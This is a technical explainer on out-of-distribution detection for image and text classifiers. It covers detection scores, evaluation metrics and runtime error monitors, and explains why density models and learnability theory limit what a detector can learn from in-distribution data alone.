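# Why models trained for one task can fail at out-of-distribution detection

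## Classifiers, detection scores and what counts as out-of-distribution

An image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, because it has no output for "neither". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such inputs by deciding whether each input comes from the distribution that supplied the classifier's training data, which makes it in-distribution (ID), or from a different one. Most detectors reuse the classifier, deriving a measure of how familiar the input is from the numbers the network computes in choosing between "cat" and "dog". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the airplane example to argue that this reuse is fundamentally mistaken. If the airplane has the traits that separate cats from dogs inside the network, the classifier will confidently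 assign it to one of the two classes, however little it looks like either. Detectors of this kind still do well on many benchmarks, so the harder question is when they work and why they fail.

Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but Li, Lu and colleagues trace the study of the problem in deep learning to 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called for methods that hold up when the data change. Shortly afterwards, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, introduced a simple detector and a way to test it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They worried that classifiers could fail silently. For example, a diagnostic model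 might classify a difficult case with high confidence instead of passing it to a doctor. They posed two problems, which were to predict whether a classifier will get an input wrong and to predict whether the input comes from a different distribution. These problems are easy to confuse, but the difference between them is important.

### From an image to a probability

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $h(x)$, its features. There are typically hundreds of these. A final layer then computes one number for each class $k$, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

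$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Logits of 5 for cat and 2 for dog give cat a probability of about 0.95. Logits of 12 and 9 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities also sum to one over the known classes, so "dog" gains whatever probability "cat" loses on the airplane.

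Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, averaged over the training images, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss on an image is 0.05 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Gradient descent raises the correct logit and lowers the others, with a stronger effect the further the prediction is from the label. Lowering the loss therefore favors putting every cat on the cat side of the decision boundary and every dog on the dog side, with as large a margin as possible. The training images are all cats and dogs, so the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with an airplane.

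### Four detection scores

A detection score $s(x)$ is a number computed for each input $x$. The detector accepts the input as ID if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise, so a higher score means the input looks more like ID data. Practitioners usually set the threshold from ID data alone, for instance so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted. The four scores below are post-hoc, meaning they can be applied to an already trained classifier without retraining it.

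The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

The idea behind using the top class's probability as a detection score is that it should be lower when an input belongs to none of the network's classes. The probability can mislead if read as a literal degree of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received a probability of 91% on average. The probability still worked as a detection score because a detector only needs the ordering to be right, and a real digit scored higher than a noise image about nine times in ten.

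Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, work from the logits before softmax. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here set to 1. The sign needs care, because familiar inputs have low energy. The detection score is therefore the negative energy, $s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$, which is high for familiar inputs like the other scores. For logits of 5 and 2 it is 5.05, and for logits of 12 and 9 it is 12.05, so the energy score separates two inputs that MSP treats as identical. An identity ties the two scores together:

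$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

On familiar inputs, the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, and Liu and colleagues argue that adding the two loses part of the signal. In their example, a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a house number from the street-view dataset SVHN, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

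Other scores skip the logits and measure distance among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, together with a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how much features vary around their class means in each direction. The score is the negated squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

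$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to distance from the mean in directions where the training features vary little. Lee and colleagues justify the formula by showing algebraically that if each class's features form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might form such clouds, but this converse doesn't follow from the algebra. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) found that real features failed a statistical test for normality.

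Their own score assumes no particular shape. It scales each feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector, $z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

For CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score used $k = 50$. On one network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on five outside datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, this score wrongly accepted 29% of OOD images on average. Mahalanobis distance and energy each accepted 38%, and MSP accepted 58%. The results for Mahalanobis distance varied widely between datasets. It accepted only 9% of the SVHN house numbers, far fewer than the nearest-neighbour score did, but 84% of the Places365 scenes.

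### Measuring a detector

The percentages just given are FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means ID.

The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID input scores higher in five of the six possible ID–OOD pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of three ID inputs means accepting all three, so the highest threshold that works is 0.6. At that threshold,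 one of the two OOD inputs, the one scoring 0.7, is also accepted, so FPR95 is 0.5.

One detection score can be better than another on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. In Liu and colleagues' tests on SVHN, replacing MSP with energy cut FPR95 from 48% to 36% but also lowered AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910. Energy did better at the single threshold used for FPR95 and slightly worse over the whole range of thresholds.

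Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but in practice this greatly affects the share of alarms that are false. If ten of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 33% will flag about seven of them, along with about 50 of the 990 ID inputs, so roughly seven in eight alarms will be false. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve because it does depend on the proportion of OOD inputs.

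### Covariate and semantic shift, near and far

Two kinds of change can make an input OOD. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their labels remain valid, as when a model trained on photographs is given cartoons, or one trained on daylight scenes is given dark ones. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, like the airplane. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. It defines semantic shift as the case where the test labels and training labels do not overlap. Detecting semantic shift while still classifying the known classes is also called open-set recognition.

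*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, since an input can move along either or both. Inputs can also move different distances along each axis, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades test images by their distance from the ID data on each. The list of classes can affect which axis a change belongs to. For example, snow is background in a photograph of a dog, but "snow" is also a label in ImageNet-21K, a large image collection.

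Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts a known class in an unfamiliar style as ID, because a good classifier ought to recognise it. Wang and colleagues see a use for both a detector that flags a bicycle as an unknown concept and one that warns that night has fallen and performance on familiar categories may drop. They also point out that a network that is better at ignoring changes of lighting or style may retain less trace of those changes for a detector to find.

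Benchmarks also divide OOD data into near OOD, which resembles the ID data, and far OOD, which clearly differs from it. *COOkeD* calls a dataset near if it only brings new classes and far if it also changes the look of the images. In practice, researchers tend to define the two categories by listing specific datasets. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) follows a common benchmark for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. It uses CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD. Closeness to the ID data also affects detection in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel took a network that labels parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and used MSP to detect words from other sources. AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from weblogs, whose style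 is closer to newswire.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unseen classes and mistakes

An OOD detector may be meant to flag inputs from another distribution, inputs of an unseen class, or inputs that the model will get wrong. Three pictures given to the cat-and-dog classifier show that an input can belong to one of these groups without belonging to all three.

| Input | From another distribution? | Of an unseen class? | Will the classifier be wrong? |
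|---|---|---|---|
| Ink drawing of a cat | Yes | No | Depends on the classifier |
| Photograph of an airplane | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Dim photograph of a curled-up dog, of a kind common in the training data | No | No | Quite possibly |

Only the airplane belongs in all three sets. A detector that flags the drawing is right by the first standard, wrong by the second, and right by the third only if the classifier fails on drawings. A perfect OOD detector would not flag the dim photograph, even though it is a hazard.

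The same score can also work better for detecting errors than for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts. MSP separated the classifier's correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 0.89, but separated posts on the 15 training subjects from posts on the other five with an AUROC of only 0.75.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that the third target is the one that matters for safety. The paper studies runtime monitors, which watch a network in use and reject its unsafe predictions. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and proposes judging monitors by how well they reject everything outside that scope. It argues that OOD detection is a poor stand-in for this goal, for two reasons.

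One reason is that nobody can say where the ID data end. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no step marks the point where the images become OOD. The other reason is that, even with a sharp boundary, rejecting all OOD inputs would discard some that the network gets right, making the system less useful, while accepting all ID inputs would let through some that it gets wrong, making the system unsafe.

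Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by pairing each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes designed to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. It missed more than 7% of the errors in over half of the scenarios with new classes, where OOD detection should perform best. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

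The 7% depends on the mix of inputs, and it is generous because benchmarks contain many OOD inputs. Each input of a new class is an error that a perfect detector catches. If only one input in a hundred were of a new class and the network erred on 5% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector would catch about one error in six.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance, on all 54 scenarios. The pairwise rankings changed depending on whether the target was errors or OOD inputs. One monitor, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects inputs that fall outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at predicting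 errors. If the goal is to catch errors, it seems right to evaluate monitors by the errors they catch, which are easy to count with labelled test data.

It does not settle how to catch errors. The six monitors were existing scores, evaluated against a different ground truth. Five of them need a threshold, but Guérin and colleagues did not study how to choose one. They gave each monitor the threshold that worked best on the test data, which nobody knows in advance. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) later studied how to choose thresholds for detecting errors.

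Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, later compared two monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) and found that the better one depended on whether the images were corrupted. They trained a network to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The error monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections, while the OOD monitor checked only four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges. On ordinary test images, the network failed on 20% and each monitor caught about a fifth of the failures, but the error monitor rejected fewer good images (7% of all images, against 15%). On corrupted images, the OOD monitor did better. Under heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images; the OOD monitor caught every failure and the error monitor caught about one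 in seventeen. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disrupts the network also disrupts a monitor that relies on its internal values.

The OOD monitor succeeded partly because it rejected so many images. Under heavy noise it rejected every image. In thick fog it caught nearly all the failures, but it also needlessly rejected two thirds of all images. Neither monitor was good enough to use alone, and all the monitors together, including a third that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, caught only about half the failures on ordinary images.

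Another reason to keep the targets separate is that they call for different responses. A list of likely errors does not show an operator why the network is likely to be wrong. The dim photograph of the dog needs a second look, the drawing might justify retraining on more styles, and the airplane needs a new label. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues that some kinds of OOD input are worth cleaning up and others are better thrown away.

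A detector can use separate scores and thresholds for novelty and for doubt about the label. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, with MSP as the score for doubt. They measured the share of accepted inputs that were either misclassified or OOD, averaged over all levels of caution. Adding the best novelty score lowered this share from 0.368 to 0.313 on far OOD data, while the best improvement on near OOD data was from 0.202 to 0.196. These gains are upper limits because the best pair of thresholds is chosen using the test labels, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

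In a test closer to real use, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied them to handwritten digits. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted inputs that are classified correctly against the share of ID inputs that are both accepted and classified correctly. Two scores together reached 26.0, compared with 24.4 for MSP alone and 24.9 for ReAct, a novelty score that clips unusually large activations. ReAct alone reached 30.3 when its threshold was chosen on the digits themselves, so knowing which OOD data to expect raised F1 more than adding a second score did.

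## Why the training data do not determine the best detection score

Even a detector that knew the ID distribution perfectly could rank inputs badly, because the best ranking also depends on where the OOD inputs lie. Li and colleagues make this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* as part of a broader argument that no minor change to scores, datasets or models will turn a classifier trained only on ID data into a reliable OOD detector. Mahalanobis distance reflects how unusual an input's features are, and MSP reflects how unsure the classifier is about the label, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

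The argument has three premises: the training loss concerns only the ID classes, the best detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their likelihood under the OOD distribution to their likelihood under the ID distribution, and ID data alone do not determine that ratio. All three are hard to dispute as stated, but they support only part of the conclusion.

### The premises and the objections to them

The loss does not depend on whether the network separates airplanes from the dogs. That separation depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the variety of the classes, and it is often good enough for detectors to beat chance by a wide margin. A good classifier therefore need not be a good detector, but experiments are needed to measure how often good classifiers fail at detection.

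A flawed benchmark can also make the failure look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used benchmark had a class from the training data in its OOD set. Correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since the flaw was in one benchmark and Li and colleagues worked with clean ones.

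The claim about the best detector comes from classical statistics. Write the ratio as

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, flagging the inputs with the highest $r(x)$ catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs for any given share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. The same ranking therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. It also doesn't matter how common OOD inputs are. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, Bayes' rule gives

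$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{r(x)}}$$

This probability rises with $r(x)$ whatever $\alpha$ is, so $\alpha$ affects where to put the threshold but not the order of the inputs.

The ratio is the best score only for telling two distributions apart. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that it does not depend on the loss of the prediction task. If a user wants to find the inputs on which the model does worse than it could, the best score is the regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that many different people gave to each image. The methods' ranking by regret was largely different from their ranking by OOD detection. Someone who wants a monitor for errors,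 as Guérin and colleagues do, may not want the ratio.

The remaining premise is that we can learn at most the denominator, $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, from ID data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a strong version of this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Under a mild condition, for every score there is some OOD distribution that produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data, so the detector performs at chance on it. This holds even for scores computed from the exact ID density.

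Zhang and colleagues also raise the main objection, that the OOD data people care about may be much easier to detect than this worst case. A distribution's support is the region in which it can produce inputs. One would not expect even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution to include a house number, so its support probably doesn't overlap with that of the SVHN house numbers. If so, the exact ID density would be positive on every CIFAR-10 picture and zero on every house number. It would separate the two perfectly, and using it would require knowing only that the OOD support doesn't overlap with the ID support.

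### A worked example

Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with one-dimensional data whose supports overlap. ID inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The AUROC figures below are this report's own calculations for this example, not results from their paper.

The ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

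The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density rises with $x$, so the best detection score is $-x$. This score ranks an ID input $a$ and an OOD input $b$ correctly whenever $b > a$. The difference $b - a$ is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The AUROC equals this probability, which is 0.921.

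The true ID density peaks at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so it ranks inputs by $-|x|$. It ranks the pair correctly when $|b| > |a|$, which happens when $b - a$ and $b + a$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.9214, so the AUROC is $0.9214^2 + 0.0786^2$, or 0.855. The density does worse because it gives $-2$ and 2 the same score, although an input at $-2$ is almost certainly ID.

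A model that fits the ID data less well can be a better detector. Suppose the model of the ID data is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$. Moving $\mu$ from the correct value of 0 to $-1$ raises AUROC from 0.855 to 0.919. Li and colleagues note that the best value for detection is $\mu = -\infty$, where the model ranks inputs by $-x$ and its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true ID distribution is infinite.

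Suppose the OOD inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, with the ID data unchanged. By symmetry, the density still has an AUROC of 0.855, but the AUROC of $-x$ drops to 0.079, far below chance.

| Score | OOD is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ | OOD is $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ | Equal mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-x$ | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |
| $x$ | 0.079 | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| True ID density | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

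No score is best in both worlds, and the ID data can't show which world the detector is in. But ID density is a sensible hedge when the direction of novelty is unknown. It is optimal for an equal mixture of the two worlds, because the ratio becomes $e^{-2}\cosh(2x)$, which grows with the distance from 0 in either direction. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove more generally that ranking by ID density gives the highest possible AUROC if OOD inputs are uniform over the region that ID inputs occupy, because the numerator of the ratio is then constant there.

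Scoring by density can still fail. Zhang and colleagues describe OOD distributions that move the ID data between points of equal density. For example, if the ID data follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the OOD data could be their absolute values. Both sets of inputs then have the same distribution of densities under $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, so density has an AUROC of 0.5, while the score $-x$ reaches 0.75.

### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

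For images, the ID density is unknown and a generative model has to estimate it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such estimates can identify unfamiliar images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that transforms images step by step into a simple distribution and can therefore compute a density for each one. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images.

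A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits the higher likelihood, and the same thing happened with two other types of generative model. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the result by splitting the average log-likelihood in two. For test images from a distribution $q$ and a model $p_\theta$,

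$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(q)$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the test images, and the entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied those images are. Plain, repetitive images have low entropy, which can outweigh a poor fit.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow on house numbers and measured 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so the entropy of the house numbers can't be much above that. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave 2.389 bits per dimension on the same images, so that figure must include a mismatch of at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits the house numbers badly but still assigns them high likelihood because they are so simple. Comparing the two models' likelihoods estimates the density ratio and would reveal the mismatch. This comparison requires a model of a second distribution,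 and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) likewise scores images against an auxiliary reference distribution.

Researchers disagree about whether detection fails because density is a poor score or because models estimate it badly. Zhang and colleagues blame the models. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, a correct model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers zero density, so any positive value is an error. They show that even a model with good samples and a good likelihood on held-out data can make this error. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) identify a likely cause of this error in flows, which learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and other image properties that are not specific to the training set.

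### Coordinates and typicality

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect model. Density measures probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function $f$ re-describes each input without losing any information, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}$$

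where the last factor corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density.

Replacing $x$ by $u = \Phi(x)$ in the one-dimensional example makes the ID data uniform between 0 and 1. Every input then has a density of 1, so the AUROC of density falls from 0.855 to 0.5. The score $-u$ still reaches 0.921 because the order of the inputs hasn't changed. Le Lan and Dinh show that suitable coordinates can produce any ranking of the points by density, including the reverse of the original. Changing coordinates doesn't affect the ratio $r(x)$, because the stretching factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

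These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because Le Lan and Dinh assume that the ID density is positive everywhere. If the supports are disjoint, the exact density is zero on OOD inputs and stays zero under any change of coordinates, so it remains a perfect detector. But a flow like Glow gives every image a positive density, so the choice of coordinates matters again when the density is estimated.

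Another response to the house numbers is to check whether an input is typical, rather than whether its density is high. Most of the probability in a high-dimensional distribution can lie far from its densest point. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, units away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed accepting an input only if it falls in the model's typical set, where the log-density is close to its average value. This test would also reject an image with an unusually high likelihood. It worked in some cases, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

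Typicality also depends on which property is measured. Li and colleagues compare two properties of a standard normal sample, its distance from the origin and the average of its coordinates. The origin is extremely unusual by distance but ordinary by average, which should be close to 0. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at exactly the expected distance, 55.4, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The typical set is defined by log-density, so it again depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that every input passes the typicality test in the uniform coordinates above.

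Li and colleagues conclude that a detector needs a description of the data that keeps only the differences that matter. In their example, the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and half of the images are dogs and half are cats. A typical dog breed then has a probability of 0.0005 and a typical cat breed 0.05. A model of breed frequencies would make dogs look 100 times more unusual than cats, which doesn't help detect airplanes. A model of just "dog" and "cat" would avoid this, but choosing that level of detail requires some prior idea of what should count as OOD.

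### Does a better density model detect better?

Li and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, they fitted the Gaussian mixture used to compute Mahalanobis distance to the features of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They then moved the mixture's covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all feature directions alike. AUROC for detecting the new classes in ImageNet-OOD rose steadily, even though the mixture fitted the ID data less and less well.

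They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces were poor detectors, but beyond some point AUROC fell as the likelihood rose. The last test used the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained to remove noise from ImageNet pictures. Its error at this task was the detection score. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The generator could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

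A better fit to the ID data therefore doesn't guarantee better detection. But all three models are approximations, so the tests don't show that a correct density would fail. The Gaussian mixture is especially crude, because Sun and colleagues found that real features are far from normally distributed.

Järve and colleagues found a case where the more capable density estimator was also the better detector. They trained a diffusion model on a classifier's features instead of on pixels and used it to compute the density of each input. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and similar images as near OOD, the log-density had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.906 for the nearest-neighbour score. Simpler density estimates from the same features did much worse, with 0.692 for a single Gaussian and 0.629 for a Gaussian mixture.

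On ImageNet-200, the same method scored 0.522 on near OOD data, barely above chance. A single Gaussian reached 0.709 and the best existing method 0.837. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. That would fit the view that estimation is the main obstacle, but they did not test a larger model.

### What a detector can learn from ID data alone

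These examples leave open whether some cleverer method could always find the best score, given enough ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turn this into a precise question. Take a set of possible worlds, each with an ID distribution and an OOD distribution, and a family $\mathcal{S}$ of scores. A learning algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled ID examples and no OOD examples, and outputs a score from the family. Detection is learnable under AUROC if some algorithm satisfies

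$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{AUROC}(s) - \mathrm{AUROC}(A(\text{data}))\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

in every world of the set, with the same $\epsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. In words, the algorithm must approach the best score in the family, whichever world it is in. A parallel definition uses risk, the expected loss from misclassifying ID inputs and accepting OOD inputs.

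Fang and colleagues prove that, except for trivial families of scores, detection is not learnable in either sense if the set contains every possible world. The one-dimensional example shows why and gives a short proof under AUROC. Let the set contain only the two worlds with OOD distributions $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$, and let the family include $x$, $-x$ and the ID density.

1. The ID distribution is the same in both worlds, so the algorithm's training data, and hence its choice of score, can't depend on which world it is in.
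2. The AUROC of any score against the equal mixture of the two OOD distributions is the average of its AUROCs in the two worlds.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score exceeds 0.855 against the mixture. The algorithm's average over the two worlds is therefore at most 0.855, and it does no better than that in at least one of them.
4. The best score in each world reaches 0.921. The shortfall of at least 0.066 stays the same however large $n$ is.

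More ID data would let the algorithm estimate the ID density more accurately, but that density was never the missing piece.

The impossibility result for risk depends on a stricter definition, in which Fang and colleagues require one detector to be nearly optimal for every possible share of OOD inputs. When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, it is better to accept the shared inputs if OOD inputs are rare and to reject them if OOD inputs are common. No single detector can do both, even if it is designed with exact knowledge of both distributions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give the learner the share of OOD inputs in advance and point out that detection can then be learnable in some cases despite overlap.

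If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, the exact ID density can separate them, but this doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn where the ID support ends. Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension (a measure of flexibility), which normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. For fully connected networks, they find that detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. A detector that memorised its training images and rejected everything else would succeed only after seeing nearly every image that the ID distribution can produce.

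Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen this negative result by dropping all limits on the family of detectors and letting the number of examples needed depend on the ID distribution (non-uniform learnability). Even then, disjoint supports do not guarantee that detection is learnable. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, so an algorithm must either reject much of the ID data or risk accepting much of the OOD data. If half of the test inputs are OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error rate below 25% for every pair of ID and OOD distributions with disjoint supports. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

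The positive results all assume something about how the ID and OOD distributions are related. When only finitely many ID distributions are possible, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under risk exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, a single detector must come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance both on the ID data and against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. The two-world example shows how different OOD distributions can require different detectors.

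A more concrete assumption is that the ID and OOD supports are at least $\tau$ apart, which is one way to formalise far OOD. Under this assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training example and accepts any input inside a ball. Because of the gap, no ball contains an OOD input, so the detector never accepts one. With enough examples, the balls cover nearly all of the ID data. If the ID support also has a known maximum width, one limit on the number of examples needed holds for every world in the set. Fang and colleagues similarly find that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues succeeds in the far OOD case if the input space is closed and bounded.

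Near OOD is harder. Fang and colleagues leave it as an open question, because some near OOD tasks may involve overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain guarantees without a fixed gap in two cases:

- **Smooth densities.** The supports are disjoint, and either the ID or the OOD density can change only at a limited rate. If the OOD density is the smooth one, it must be zero on the ID support and small nearby, so small balls around the training examples are nearly safe.
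- **Convex ID support.** The ID support has no holes or dents, and the ID distribution has a density. The algorithm accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Without a density this can fail, for instance when most of the ID data lie exactly on the edge of a circle. The hull of any finite sample then misses nearly all of them.

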